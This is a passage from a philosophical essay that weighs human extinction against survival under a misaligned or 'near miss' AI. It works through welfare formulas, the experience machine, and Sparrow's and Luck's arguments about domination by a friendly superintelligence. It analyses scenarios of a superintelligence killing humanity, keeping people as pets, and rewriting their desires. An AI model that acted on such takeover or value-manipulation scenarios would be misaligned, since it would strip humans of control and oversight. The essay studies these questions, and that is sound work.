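Extinction and a distorted future share the whole loss only if the distortion is complete and permanent. Otherwise, survival may leave a chance of later recovery or keep part of what made the good future good. Contented dependence, for example, keeps 400 of the 1,000 billion units. But those 400 billion are already on the left side of the formula, as the welfare of the people who live in that future, so they don't belong in X either.

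In an abstract published by Queen's University, the philosopher Owen Clifton raises a different problem for the utilitarian account of what is lost in extinction. Extinction seems to matter terribly if it prevents a utopia but not if it prevents a dystopia, yet the dystopia may contain more net happiness. For example, 110 billion impaired lives at +10 come to 1,100 billion, more than the total for the ten billion splendid lives. On the total view, a near miss that produced those impaired lives wouldn't have destroyed any potential. Someone who shares Clifton's judgment about dystopias will find it hard to defend distorted survival by pointing to what extinction destroys, because when the distorted future is the only alternative, extinction destroys only that future.

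### The deaths of people now alive

Even a painless extinction kills eight billion people, whereas distorted survival need not kill anyone. Epicureans deny that death harms the person who dies, so for them painless deaths add nothing to X.

Jeff McMahan compares a person's death with the life they would have had without its cause. On this view, a typical person in the earlier example loses 45 units, so eight billion people lose 360 billion. That total might seem to be the right value for X.

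With a critical level of 30, the impaired lives of the ten billion new people have a total value of −200 billion. The near miss takes 40 of the 45 units that each person now alive would have had, whether or not it kills them. Survival therefore adds only 5 units each, or 40 billion in all, which brings the total to −160 billion, still worse than extinction. This future would rank above extinction if X were 360 billion, but that would require the people now alive to keep all 45 units.

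There is also a risk of counting the 40 billion twice. It can count as welfare that existing people enjoy if they survive, or as harm that death does to them if they don't, but both refer to the same years of life. With a critical level of 15, the new people in impaired lives contribute −50 billion. Counting the existing people's remaining welfare once gives −10 billion, so the future ranks below extinction. Counting it again as a harm of death gives +30 billion, which wrongly ranks the future above extinction.

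In torment the sign is the other way round, so counting the deaths makes extinction compare better.

McMahan's comparison is harder to apply when the damage builds up slowly. Mogensen discusses a person who dies of an illness that had already made her life worse for many years. Imagining her without the illness also changes her past. Similarly, if an AI had distorted human life for fifty years before killing everyone, imagining history without the AI would change those fifty years too, so it would be unclear how bad the extinction was as a separate event. It would still make sense to ask the narrower question of whether extinction was worse than another fifty distorted years.

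A real extinction might also be agonizing. Torres argues that people who knew it was coming would suffer in a way that victims of ordinary disasters don't, because they could no longer tell each other that it wasn't the end of the world. This suffering would belong in X. But torment falls 1,000 billion units below zero, so for X to be as bad, dying would have to cause each of the eight billion people 125 units of suffering, which is more than the 100 units in a whole life of torment.

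### The process and the condition

Torres sorts views about extinction by separating the process of going extinct from the condition of being extinct. On *equivalence views*, extinction is bad only insofar as the process causes suffering or cuts lives short. On *further-loss views*, being extinct is also bad. On *pro-extinctionist views*, being extinct would be better than continuing to exist, although most people who hold these views reject any violent means of achieving it.

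Torres then asks what each position implies if a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, causes the extinction. In one scenario, it uses good philosophical arguments to persuade everyone not to have children, and humanity dies out over 120 years. In another, it attacks with drones or engineered pathogens. In a third, it kills everyone instantly, without pain or warning.

| How humanity ends | Equivalence | Further loss | Pro-extinctionist |
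|---|---|---|---|
| Free choice not to have children | Not bad | Very bad | Very good |
| Violent attack | Very bad | Very bad, and being extinct adds to it | Very bad process, better condition |
| Instant, painless death | Bad only if death harms those who die | Bad even if death harms no one | Wrongful process for most, better condition |

Derek Parfit's comparison of peace, a war that kills 99% of people and a war that kills everyone illustrates the further-loss view. He thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because killing everyone ends all future value. For an equivalence theorist, the second war is worse than the first only because it kills another 1% of people. Torres holds a qualified equivalence view and still thinks a violent extinction would be almost unimaginably terrible.

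These verdicts compare extinction with humanity surviving in some ordinary way, and they can change when the alternative is distorted survival. The last 1% of people matter so much in Parfit's example because they could have rebuilt civilization. If an AI were going to keep these survivors and all their descendants in torment, killing them would remove nothing from the future that Parfit valued.

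"Further loss" therefore covers more than X does. A total utilitarian holds a further-loss view because extinction prevents good lives, but the formula already includes the lives in the distorted future, and any better lives are lost either way. Transhumanists regret extinction because it would prevent humans from turning themselves into something greater, but that too is lost either way. People who hold a further-loss view only for such reasons should set X at zero, as an equivalence theorist would for a painless and voluntary extinction.

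Equivalence theorists can easily say that torment is worse than a painless extinction, but contented dependence is a more awkward case for them. If extinction is bad only because people die, then a million years of contented lives makes survival better only to the extent that people alive today benefit. This is close to what the narrow person-affecting view implies.

### Humanity valued for its own sake

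The best candidate for a large X is the value of humanity itself. Johann Frick argues that humanity is valuable for its own sake because of its unique intellectual, emotional and ethical capacities, and that recognizing this value involves caring whether humanity continues to exist. This explains why many people want humanity to last without wanting as many people as possible to be alive at once. G. A. Cohen defends a more general conservatism, according to which we have reason to keep a valuable thing even when something more valuable could replace it.

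Cohen thought this attitude was incompatible with always bringing about the best outcome. Mogensen replies that a ranking of outcomes could give weight to how long valuable things last. If so, the loss of humanity can be part of what makes extinction bad, and it naturally belongs in X.

Mogensen's own objections concern whether Cohen's conservatism applies to humanity. Cohen applied it only to things that are valuable on the whole, and excluded unjust social arrangements even if they had some good features. Mogensen argues that if humanity's continued existence would involve so much suffering that total utilitarianism favours extinction, this is strong evidence that humanity isn't valuable on the whole. He also mentions Robert Nozick's claim that, after the Holocaust, the end of humankind would no longer be a special tragedy. On one reading, Nozick meant that humanity had lost its claim to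 the kind of protective concern people have for the Grand Canyon or great paintings.

Conservatism may even count against humanity. If species and ecosystems have value in themselves, a conservative should want to save them from human industry. Mogensen cites evidence that extinction rates among mammals, birds, amphibians and reptiles over the past 500 years have been at least as high as those that produced the five great mass extinctions. An AI that confined people to a small part of the planet might protect species and ecosystems fairly well.

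The force of these objections depends on who causes the suffering. In a near miss, the AI would cause the torment, so the suffering is little reason to think its victims less worth preserving. Mogensen's argument fits better where humans themselves cause the suffering, as in factory farming.

But the smoke may damage the painting, and a distorted future might preserve only part of what made humanity valuable. Suppose that humanity's own value is V and that distorted survival keeps a fraction k of it. Extinction loses all of V and distorted survival loses (1 − k)V, so the difference between them is

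X = kV

If people in constant agony keep a tenth of humanity's value, V must exceed 10 trillion units for X to exceed 1 trillion. Depression and schizophrenia would affect many of the capacities Frick has in mind without removing them, so k would presumably be higher for impaired lives. It could be higher still for people in contented dependence, though they might never get to use some of their capacities.

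Finneron-Burns, in *'Humanity'*, argues that views about what defines humanity and what makes it valuable affect each other, and that whether extinction ought to be prevented often depends on both. Contented dependence shows how much these views can matter. If humanity consists of beings whose bodies and minds resemble ours, the contented dependents clearly belong to it. Mogensen describes another approach, on which descendants continue humanity if each change leading from present people to them could be endorsed, especially changes in values. By that test, people whose values an AI had rewritten might not continue humanity, even if they looked and talked exactly like us. Very strange descendants might still continue it if they had become strange for good reasons.

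Frick says that humanity's value gives us a reason to ensure that it survives in a flourishing state, not that it "grimly soldiers on". He also thinks this reason would presumably be outweighed or cancelled if the lives of our near descendants were not worth living. So it would be odd to use his view to rank torment above extinction. His view could still support survival in a milder case, such as one where lives are impaired and a critical level puts their value slightly below zero.

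### Unfinished projects and lost achievements

Samuel Scheffler thinks that valuing something partly means wanting it to last. Much of what people value is human activity, such as singing, friendship, jokes and family celebrations, which extinction would end. He also argues that people who knew humanity's end was near would lose interest in much of what gives their lives value, even if they expected to live to a normal age.

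The second point depends on people knowing that extinction is coming, because an extinction nobody foresees would not make anyone's life less meaningful beforehand. People who learned that their great-grandchildren would be tortured, or would live as well-fed wards of an AI, might despair at least as much as people who learned that they would have no great-grandchildren.

The activities themselves are a better reason for a positive X. Torment would presumably contain no dancing and very little friendship, so extinction would take away little of either. Impaired lives would contain some of both, and contented dependence could contain a great deal. But the happiness figures already include whatever songs and friendships add to people's lives, so only their value apart from this belongs in X. Scheffler's position is also conditional, since he wants the generations to continue "under conditions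 conducive to human flourishing".

Another suggestion, which goes back to Jonathan Bennett, is that extinction would leave important business unfinished. *Unfinished Business* develops this idea as an alternative to the view that extinction is bad because of the welfare it prevents. Common examples are a complete theory of physics and world peace. An AI that kept people in contented dependence could deliver both. Whether that would finish humanity's business depends on whether people have to do the work themselves. If they do, their survival as spectators contributes nothing to X.

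Patrick Kaczmarek and Simon Beard argue that failing to keep humanity going would wrong past people who made sacrifices for later generations, because those sacrifices are worthwhile only if future people exist and have lives worth living. Impaired lives at +10 meet this condition, but it's doubtful that anyone went to war or built a cathedral so that later generations could have such lives.

*Perfectionism*, the view that excellence in pursuits such as art, science and politics is good in itself, might seem to favour almost any kind of survival. The philosopher Thomas Hurka's narrow version values the full development of capacities central to human nature. Mogensen notes that this good seems to have no negative counterpart, since nobody can develop a capacity to less than zero. If so, a future without achievements would neither add value nor subtract it.

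This changes if the average level of achievement matters. Hurka thinks averaging is more plausible for achievement than for welfare, and Mogensen supports this with the example of Francis Ford Coppola, whose career as a filmmaker might have been greater if he had retired in 1980, after *Apocalypse Now*. If the hundred billion people who have lived so far have an average achievement of 10, adding ten billion people who achieve nothing lowers it to about 9.1. An averaging perfectionist would therefore have some reason to prefer extinction to contented dependence, which makes X negative in the formula.

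Narrow perfectionism also faces a problem when an AI changes human nature. Mogensen mentions the Eloi of H. G. Wells's *The Time Machine*, feeble descendants of humans, adapted to a world where nothing is difficult. Because the Eloi have no higher capacities left to develop, narrow perfectionism seems to imply that they don't fall short of anything. An AI could produce the same result by removing curiosity and ambition from the people in its care. Few perfectionists would welcome this, so they would probably have to judge people by something other than the nature they end up with.

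### How large X would have to be

Survival ranks above extinction if its total is greater than −X. The table below gives the value of X, in billions, at which each future ties with extinction under some of the earlier premises. A zero means the future ties with extinction or ranks above it even when X is zero.

| Premises | Torment | Impaired lives | Contented dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total view (w = 1, c = 0) | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
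| Suffering weight of 2 | 2,000 | 400 | 0 |
| Suffering weight of 12 | 12,000 | 5,400 | 150 |
| Critical level of 30 | 1,300 | 200 | 0 |
| Critical level of 50 | 1,500 | 400 | 100 |

Even on the total view, torment ranks above extinction only if X exceeds 1,000 billion, the value of ten billion splendid lives at +100 each. For contented dependence, X can be much smaller. If its lives fall 10 units below a high critical level, an X of 100 billion is enough for it to tie with extinction.

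The table is also based on only ten billion people ever living in torment. A fixed X matters less as that number grows. If X is 1.2 trillion, a future of torment is better than extinction with ten billion lives but worse with thirteen billion. X could instead grow with the length of the future if every additional century of human existence has value. For survival to be better than extinction, the value of each century would then have to outweigh all the torment in it.

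Fanciullo (2024), in *Why prevent human extinction?*, argues that giving humanity any value beyond that of future welfare leads to trouble. He sets aside premature deaths by supposing that humanity can go extinct because no more people are born. He then compares extinction with three endless futures. In the first, everyone is miserable. In the second, all lives are barely not worth living, and in the third, all are barely worth living. He thinks extinction is clearly better than the first, and expects people who believe in humanity's additional value to agree. He hopes they would say the same about the second, though he thinks his argument works even if they don't. The third seems better than extinction.

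Suppose the lives in the second future are changed one at a time until it becomes the third. A view that counts only welfare ranks survival above extinction once the good in these lives exceeds the bad. A view that also gives value to humanity itself must change its ranking at a different point, or explain why the point is the same.

Suppose the second future has ten billion lives at −1 and X is only 2 billion. The total is −10 billion, so this future ranks below extinction. If 4.5 billion of those lives rise to +1, the total becomes −1 billion, which is greater than −2 billion. Survival then ranks above extinction, even though 5.5 billion people have bad lives and only 4.5 billion have equally good ones, because the value of humanity outweighs the surplus of bad lives. A defender could avoid this result by saying that humanity has its additional value only when total welfare is positive.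 But then the smallest improvement in one person's life could suddenly add the entire value of humanity to the world, and Fanciullo regards such restrictions as arbitrary.

This objection does not decisively rule out every positive X. Anyone who thinks two things matter has to accept that enough of one can make up for a shortage of the other, and people who value humanity for its own sake presumably believe that it is worth some net suffering. They may find a surplus of one billion barely bad lives among ten billion acceptable. Fanciullo's objection is much harder to answer when X is large. If X is above 1 trillion, ten billion lives in torment would be better than nobody existing, and he says that only a grossly extreme theory of value could support that claim. Frick and Scheffler don't support it, since their views include conditions about flourishing.

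### When extinction leaves animals behind

Human extinction would often leave other sentient beings alive, though the comparison so far has assumed it would leave none. Mogensen points out that an engineered pandemic could kill every human but spare most animals, because pathogens spread less easily between distantly related species.

Let E be the total welfare of all other beings if humans go extinct, minus their total welfare if humans live on in the distorted future. Survival then ranks below extinction when

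N × (h − w·s − c − a) < E − X

Animals that would live equally good lives in both outcomes don't affect the comparison, but the others could easily decide it. If extinction allowed an additional 10^15 small animals to live, each with a lifetime welfare of +0.0002, E would be +200 billion. On the total view, impaired lives, with a total of +100 billion, would then rank below extinction. If each of those animals had a lifetime welfare of −0.001 instead, E would be −1,000 billion, and even torment would tie with extinction.

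It is hard to know whether this correction makes extinction look better or worse. Mogensen cites estimates that land vertebrate populations declined by an average of 28% over four decades, and marine vertebrate populations by 22%, so an Earth without humans would probably have more wild animals. But it is unclear whether their lives are good or bad overall. If farmed animals' lives are bad, extinction has the advantage of ending animal farming. American farms alone produced nearly 9 billion chickens for meat in 2007. Extinction would not have this advantage over a future in which an AI looked after people without farming animals.

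Even if animal lives are bad, the suffering that continues after human extinction would be limited. In one or two billion years, the Sun will be bright enough to boil the oceans, and that suffering will end unless a technological civilization has carried life elsewhere. A civilization controlled by an AI could spread far beyond Earth, and if its inhabitants were tormented, their suffering might not be limited in the same way.

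### When an AI leaves successors

AI successors could make E far larger than animals could. An asteroid that killed everyone might leave no civilization, but an AI that did so could build one, perhaps with an enormous number of sentient minds. Some definitions don't count this as human extinction, so two people who agree that humanity must survive can have very different futures in mind. Torres notes that Bostrom has used "humanity" for all intelligent life that originated on Earth, which would include the AI itself. Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill use "human" for our descendants too, even non-biological ones, if they have at least comparable moral status.

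In September 2026, this question became part of a dispute about the people who build AI. AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026) argues that many of them lean towards total utilitarianism and might accept a risk of human extinction for a universe full of blissful AIs. The forum post *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA’s* names Dan Hendrycks as the essay's author, calls the essay well informed and urges effective altruists to have an answer ready. Hendrycks describes effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible, as aligned with utilitarianism.

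His account of the theory is correct, though limited. The total view counts a unit of happiness the same whether or not a human feels it. If extinction led to 10^15 AI minds at +100 that would not otherwise exist, E would be 10^17, and the 400 billion units in contented dependence would be trivial by comparison. Even the ten billion splendid lives at +100 would rank below extinction.

His evidence about what people at AI companies would do is weaker. He cites Andrew Critch, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, who estimates that about 10% of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because they think AI would be morally superior, and another 5% because they think it would be fitter to survive. These are one researcher's estimates, and believing that AI would be morally superior does not make someone a utilitarian. Much of the rest of his evidence is ties between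 AI companies and effective altruism. The AI Frontiers article also allows that perhaps none of the people it names would endorse extinction, and its warning is about how they might act if human survival conflicted with a much larger sum of happiness.

The conflict arises only if the successors are happy, and a misaligned AI has no particular reason to make them happy. It would pursue whatever goal it ended up with, which might involve no sentient minds, or many that suffer. Someone who wants a universe full of happy AIs therefore needs alignment to succeed almost as much as someone who wants a universe full of happy humans. For a total utilitarian, E is an expected value over all these possibilities, and it could well be negative.

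A universe of happy AIs also doesn't require that humans die. Carl Shulman and Bostrom use the term *super-beneficiaries* for digital minds that can turn resources into welfare much more efficiently than people can. Hendrycks reports that they describe a compromise in which such minds receive 99.99% of resources and humans keep 0.01%. If all resources would produce 10^15 units of AI welfare, and welfare rises in proportion to resources, the human share could instead produce 10^11 units, or 100 billion, of AI welfare. That is less than the 400 billion in contented dependence and equal to the total for impaired lives. But if all resources would produce 10^17 units, the human share could produce 10 trillion, and on the total view the AIs should get that share too. The compromise is therefore safe for humans only if something besides total welfare counts, or if the AIs turn out to be less efficient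 at producing welfare than the term implies.

Hendrycks's preferred alternative, *Eigenism*, weights each person's concern for others by how closely they are connected. Under this view, a human future can easily rank above a happier one with only AIs in it. But the ranking then depends on who is judging, and the aim so far has been to find one that doesn't. The same weights could also reduce concern for people tormented in a distorted future, since they might live thousands of years from now with minds that an AI had altered beyond recognition.

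## Is losing control a harm in itself, even for people who are content?

The people in contented dependence have comfortable lives at +40, and so far the formula has charged nothing for the control they have lost. Whether it should depends on why control matters. Someone who says that losing it would be terrible could mean any of four things:

1. Control is useful, because people who run their own affairs can protect their health, their friendships and whatever else they care about.
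2. Control is part of a person's welfare, so her life goes worse without it even if she never notices.
3. Control has value apart from welfare, so a world of self-governing people is better even if nobody's life goes better for it.
4. Taking control away from people wrongs them.

If control matters only for its effects, it can change a ranking only by changing what we predict will happen. When nobody can overrule an AI, its small mistakes may accumulate, so we should distrust any prediction that people who depend on it will stay content. But the case fixes happiness at 45 and suffering at 5 for every life, however long the future lasts. Those figures already include the effects of being unable to protect oneself, so including them in *a* as well would count them twice.

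If control is part of welfare or has a value of its own, its loss belongs in a. The total view gives the same sum either way, but other theories treat the two cases differently. Suppose a is 50 and each life is otherwise at +40. If control is part of welfare, each life comes to −10 and is bad for the person living it, so under the procreation asymmetry all ten billion lives count against survival. If the value of control is separate, each life is still at +40 and good for the person living it. On a narrow person-affecting view, the loss of that separate value would not count at all.

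The claim that an AI wrongs people by taking control from them is about acts. It can rank outcomes only if we add that wrongs make an outcome worse, and an AI that killed everyone would presumably wrong them at least as seriously. The claim also fits later generations badly, since they never had any control for the AI to take. And if people voted unanimously to hand over control, perhaps nobody would have wronged them, though they would have lost just as much control.

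### What the experience machine tests

Hedonists deny that control is part of welfare. The best-known argument against them is Robert Nozick's *experience machine*, from 1974. Nozick imagined a machine that stimulates your brain so that you seem to be writing a great novel or making a friend, while you float in a tank with electrodes attached to your head. He asked whether you should plug in for life, and he expected most people to refuse.

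Nozick later added details to rule out irrelevant reasons for refusing the machine. In the 1989 version, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* reproduces, friendly beings from another galaxy provide the machines, everyone else can have one too, and you forget plugging in. If most people still refuse, the best explanation may be that contact with reality is good for us in itself. This argument is inconclusive, because most people's preferences don't determine what is good for them, and a better explanation of the refusals would undermine it.

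Most people refuse to enter the experience machine. In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, Weijers (2013) reports that 66 of 79 first-year students surveyed preferred reality. But about a third of those who refused gave reasons that broke the rules of the thought experiment, such as a fear that the machine would malfunction. Others said they had responsibilities to their families. Philosophers don't seem to be much better at following the rules. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a 2018 study by Löhr in which failures of imagination affected 46% of the philosophers who chose reality and 39% of the laypeople.

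### Reversing the choice

People might also refuse to enter the experience machine because they prefer to keep things as they are. Felipe De Brigard tested this by asking students to imagine that they were already in the machine and whether they would want to leave. In The Chronicle of Higher Education's retelling, a man apologizes for the mix-up and offers to unplug you.

When real life meant a maximum-security prison, 87% chose to stay in the machine, compared with 50% when it meant being a multimillionaire artist in Monaco. De Brigard attributed the results to *status quo bias*, an irrational preference for the way things already are. His chapter *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025) adds risk aversion as another possible influence.

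The prison result is weak evidence for this. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that only 13% chose reality when De Brigard reversed the choice, but that figure is 3 of the 24 students in the prison version, who would have been leaving a pleasant life for a prison cell. The Monaco version is a better test, and students split evenly on it. But Basil Smith pointed out that this result is confounded too, because leaving the machine might have meant leaving every friend they thought they had.

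Weijers tried to remove the bias altogether. He asked participants what would be best for a stranger, Boris, who has unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and half in reality. Boris had nearly all his most enjoyable experiences in the machine, and he must now choose one or the other for good. This time 54.5% chose the machine. In slides for a later talk, *Experience Machine Experiments* (2018), Weijers attributes 16 percentage points of the rise from Nozick's case to removing irrelevant features, 12 to asking about a stranger instead of oneself, and another 12 to splitting the stranger's past between the machine and reality.

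Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, noticed that Boris would also be much happier in the machine. A participant could think that reality matters and still consider this much extra pleasure worth more. So Rowland ran the survey again, but made Boris equally happy either way, and 73 of 81 people chose reality. The main results are:

| What people chose between | Respondents | Chose the machine |
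|---|---|---|
| Nozick's original case | 79 | 16% |
| Already in the machine, prison outside | 24 | 87% |
| Already in the machine, Monaco outside | 24 | 50% |
| Boris, much happier in the machine | about 80 | 54.5% |
| Boris, equally happy either way | 81 | 10% |
| Later survey, machine for oneself | 140 | 42% |
| Later survey, family and friends have plugged in too | 101 | 68% |

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that Rowland's study is severely undermined because participants had no way to answer that the two lives were equally good. That seems too harsh, because Rowland asked people to explain their choice, and only one of the 73 said that it made no difference. A bigger limitation is that choosing reality required no sacrifice from Boris, so even a very slight preference for it would produce a large majority.

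Together, the surveys suggest that many people place some value on living in reality, and that around half would give it up for a much more enjoyable life. Some of this apparent attachment to reality is attachment to other people, since the share willing to plug in rose from 42% to 68% in Weijers's later surveys when family and friends had plugged in too. People in contented dependence keep their families and live in the real world, so they lose less than someone in a tank.

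People who are content under someone else's control have still lost their own, and these surveys hardly test that loss. The closest they come is a change of wording between two versions of the Boris survey. In the earlier version, people in the machine "still made autonomous decisions", and 75 of 124 students (about 60%) chose it. In the later version, people only felt that they made such decisions, and 54.5% chose it. With different students and samples this small, the six-point gap could easily be chance. Nozick's users also program their own experiences, and nobody has enslaved them. The surveys are decent evidence that most people think something besides how life feels can matter, but they don't show how bad it is to live under someone else's power.

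### A kind master is still a master

Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, argues that a superintelligence would dominate us however well it treated us. He starts from a 1970 remark by Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, that if we were lucky the machines might keep us as pets. Sparrow supposes that they do and asks what would be wrong with being a pet.

His answer relies on the philosopher Philip Pettit's republican theory of freedom. For Pettit, one party dominates another to the extent that it meets three conditions: it has the capacity to interfere, it can do so on an arbitrary basis, and the interference would affect choices that the other is in a position to make. Power is arbitrary if nothing forces whoever holds it to track the interests of the people affected, as they themselves judge those interests. Sparrow's argument then goes roughly as follows:

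1. A superintelligence would have the capacity to interfere in human choices.
2. Its power would be compatible with human freedom only if people could contest its decisions and, as a last resort, stop it, as citizens can overthrow a government.
3. A superintelligence could defeat any human attempt to stop it.
4. Its power would therefore be arbitrary, even if it used that power only for our benefit or never used it at all.
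5. So it would dominate us, and we would not be free.

Even if an AI consulted people before it acted, it would still be choosing to listen. Sparrow also considers an AI that is certain never to want to harm us. He admits that this case pushes republican intuitions to their limits, but maintains that we would still be subject to the AI's whims, because it could harm us if it wanted to. We would be free only if it *could not* act against our interests, presumably because its design made it unable to want to.

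He doubts that anyone could impose such limits on a superintelligence, or that a machine with them would count as an agent. He also warns that fixing its motives would make it more dangerous if its idea of our interests differed from ours. The one design that would prevent domination would therefore also make a slight error about our interests permanent.

Sparrow also uses Pettit's *eyeball test*, which asks whether people can look each other in the eye without fear or deference. Humans would fail it with a superintelligence. They would have a strong incentive to keep the AI happy, as dogs and cats do with their owners, and worrying about its reaction would make it hard for them to plan. People would feel some of this harm, and that part belongs in s. The contented dependents presumably feel little of it, so the case that they are harmed depends almost entirely on the claim that domination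 is bad even when nobody minds.

Sparrow concludes that if superintelligence is a real possibility, we should reconsider whether to research AI at all. But he allows that in some circumstances we should perhaps agree to become an AI's pet, and he doesn't say that this would be worse than extinction.

### Would a benevolent God be bad for us?

In *Freedom, AI and God*, Luck (2024) restates Sparrow's argument that we should want to be free, so we should not want anything to dominate us, so we should not want a friendly superintelligence to exist. He then replaces the superintelligence with God, using the philosopher Richard Swinburne's conception of God to avoid relying on any one religion. Swinburne conceives of God as an all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly free agent, and derives perfect goodness from those attributes.

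Every reason Sparrow gives seems to apply to God too. God would be benevolent, but a dictator might be too. God might listen to us, but we couldn't overthrow God if we disagreed, or look God in the eye as equals. Like an AI that can't want certain things, God can't want anything immoral, and people don't usually think that makes God less of an agent. So anyone who accepts Sparrow's argument should also hope that God doesn't exist. A committed republican could accept this, but Luck expects it to surprise many people who like Pettit's theory.

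Luck responds by denying that we should want to be completely free. He imagines that humanity uses a friendly superintelligence to transform itself, grows decadent and decides to attack any alien civilization that might threaten its luxury. If the AI can't act against human interests, humans destroy or dominate all sentient life everywhere, but if it can, it stops them. Luck thinks the second future is clearly better, even though an AI dominates us in it. He concludes that we should want to be *optimally* free, which means being as free as possible while something with the right motives can still intervene when it would be right to do so.

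Luck finds a parallel in parenting. Anca Gheaus argues that parents must be able to dominate their children to some extent, because removing that power entirely would deprive children of the care and intimacy they need. Luck accepts that adults differ from children in important ways, and uses the example only to show that domination is sometimes permissible.

The alien example shows that preventing an atrocity can be worth some domination, but not that the domination is harmless. It would presumably have been better still if humans had called off the attack themselves. The example therefore doesn't fully support Luck's conclusion that if a friendly superintelligence turned out to be bad, the loss of freedom would not be the reason, provided the right kind of agent had caused that loss.

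A near miss, meaning an AI whose values are slightly wrong, would also have trouble meeting Luck's condition. The right kind of agent interferes only for the right reasons, and this AI will sometimes be mistaken about which reasons those are. Luck isn't confident that even a friendly superintelligence would meet the condition.

### A lost good or a positive evil

Sparrow asks whether to build a superintelligence, so he compares dependence on one with a world without one. Luck says in a footnote that a bad best case would settle the matter only if the other options were no worse. Neither compares unfree survival with extinction.

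Extinction also ends human freedom, so someone who objects to dependence because freedom is precious has no obvious reason to prefer extinction. But nobody is dominated in an empty world. Whether losing control is worse than extinction therefore depends on whether it deprives people of something good or subjects them to something bad.

Suppose control is only a good, worth 30 units in a free and otherwise identical life. A free person would then be at +70, and a person who lost control to the AI would be at +40, compared with zero for extinction. Even if control were worth 1,000 units, the person without it would still be at +40, because that figure never included any value for control. The loss could be enormous compared with a free future without pushing anyone below the neutral level, so a is zero in the comparison with extinction.

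If domination is bad in itself, as pain is, then a is positive. An AI that controlled contented dependence would presumably control the other futures too, so a applies to all three. The values per life are:

| a | Torment | Impaired lives | Contented dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −100 | +10 | +40 |
| 10 | −110 | 0 | +30 |
| 20 | −120 | −10 | +20 |
| 40 | −140 | −30 | 0 |
| 50 | −150 | −40 | −10 |

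Contented dependence ranks below extinction once a exceeds 40. Impaired lives ranks below extinction once a exceeds 10, so anyone who ranks contented dependence below extinction on these grounds should rank impaired lives below it too. With a critical level of 30, contented dependence is worth only 10 units before a is subtracted, so it also ranks below extinction once a exceeds 10.

There is some reason to think that domination is more than the absence of a good. A slave whose master lets her do as she likes may have far more practical control over her day than someone too ill to manage her own affairs. Many people would still say that something is wrong with the slave's situation that isn't wrong with the patient's, and that it would remain wrong if the slave were happy. Pettit's theory explains the difference, because illness alone doesn't put the patient under anyone's power. By the same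 reasoning, losing control to an AI too simple to count as an agent might be more like illness than slavery.

Showing that the evil is worth more than 40 units is much harder. That would make living contentedly under a kind master at least two-fifths as bad as a life of torment with no happiness in it. Sparrow observes that many women and many employees already know what it is like to live with someone who can interfere with them at whim. Their situations are often bad, but few people would say that being subject to such power is enough to make their lives not worth starting. Children live under their parents' power for years, and we don't usually think it would have been better to skip childhood. These comparisons don't rule out a figure above 40, because a superintelligence would have more power than any husband, employer or parent, and people could never leave. But they do suggest that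 a figure that high needs a separate argument.

A high figure also has a problem that critical levels share. If a is 50, each contented dependent counts for −10 and each person in torment for −150. More than 150 billion contented dependents would then be worse than ten billion people in torment. Someone could avoid this by making each additional person's domination count for less as the population grows, but it is hard to see why the last person under the AI's power should matter less than the first.

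### Models from excellence and justice

Perfectionists understand excellence as a good that nobody can have less than none of. If governing oneself is an excellence, the same is true of control, and losing it means losing a good. Mogensen illustrates the difference between excellence and welfare with Achilles, who could either die young and glorious at Troy or go home to a long, contented life. Contented dependence would give everyone something like the second life. But Achilles was choosing between two lives, and he could prefer the glorious one without thinking the other was worse than never having lived.

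Averaging achievement over generations is again the exception. Dependents who each achieve 4 would lower a past average of 10, so their existence would count against survival even though each achieved something. A critical level for achievement has a similar effect. If that level were 5, each dependent would count for −1.

But neither rule is specifically about losing control. Mogensen describes Hurka's principle that the first ascent of a mountain is the most valuable, and later ones are worth less and less until they are worth nothing. Unless there is an endless supply of new things to do, the achievements of a completely free humanity would eventually lose value too, and judged by the average, it would be better for history to end at some point, whoever was in charge. A perfectionist could instead rank worlds only by their highest achievement, which is how Mogensen reads one passage in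 Parfit. An undistinguished million years under an AI would then make a world neither better nor worse.

Justice is a better model for treating domination as an evil. Mogensen suggests that justice may be valuable only because it excludes injustice, in which case there would be least injustice if no more people were born. If freedom from domination works the same way, an empty world is perfect in that respect. He adds that other values could outweigh this, and that almost nobody has written about how to add up injustices, so there is little basis for estimating the size of a. John Rawls held that we should tolerate an injustice only to avoid a greater one. If avoiding domination had the same strict priority, no amount of comfort could make up for living under an AI.

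People have dominated each other throughout history and would probably continue to do so without any AI. Someone who thinks that no happiness can outweigh domination should therefore also rank nearly any realistic future below extinction, including those in which alignment succeeds. Giving domination a finite weight a avoids this conclusion, but then the size of a has to be defended.

### When the AI produces the contentment

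An AI could make people content by looking after them well, or by altering their minds so that they no longer objected to losing control. Shelly Kagan's example of the deceived businessman helps to separate the two. The businessman is happy because he believes that his family loves him and his colleagues respect him, but they are pretending for their own gain, and he never finds out. Most people think his life would have been better if his beliefs had been true, though it would have felt the same. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer suspect that moral judgments distort such comparisons, because a life in contact with reality can also benefit other people.

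Even if we trust the judgment about the businessman, it only means that one life is better than another. Hardly anyone would say it would have been better if he had never existed. So deception, like the loss of control, may take away much of what made a life good without making it bad.

An AI could change what people want, tell them so, and leave them grateful, without deceiving anyone. Hindriks and Douven tested a slightly similar case by replacing the experience machine with a pill that makes people feel better without changing how they see the world. The share who preferred pleasure rose from 29% to 53%. This suggests that many people don't object to artificial happiness itself, at least when they can choose it, though the contented dependents may never have had that choice.

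Manipulation also creates a problem for Pettit's theory. He holds that power isn't arbitrary if something forces it to track people's interests as they judge them, but an AI that could rewrite those judgments could make them match whatever it planned to do. This can still count as domination under his theory because the people couldn't have stopped it. The eyeball test is less reliable here because Pettit assumes that people usually have an accurate sense of their relationships, and an AI could give them the confidence of free citizens without giving them any power.

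Rewriting someone's desires also actually interferes with her choices, probably more deeply than anything else could. An AI that could do this but doesn't and an AI that does it to every newborn both dominate people, but the second seems much worse. If a exceeds 40 anywhere, it most plausibly does so in the second case.

### How much control, and over what

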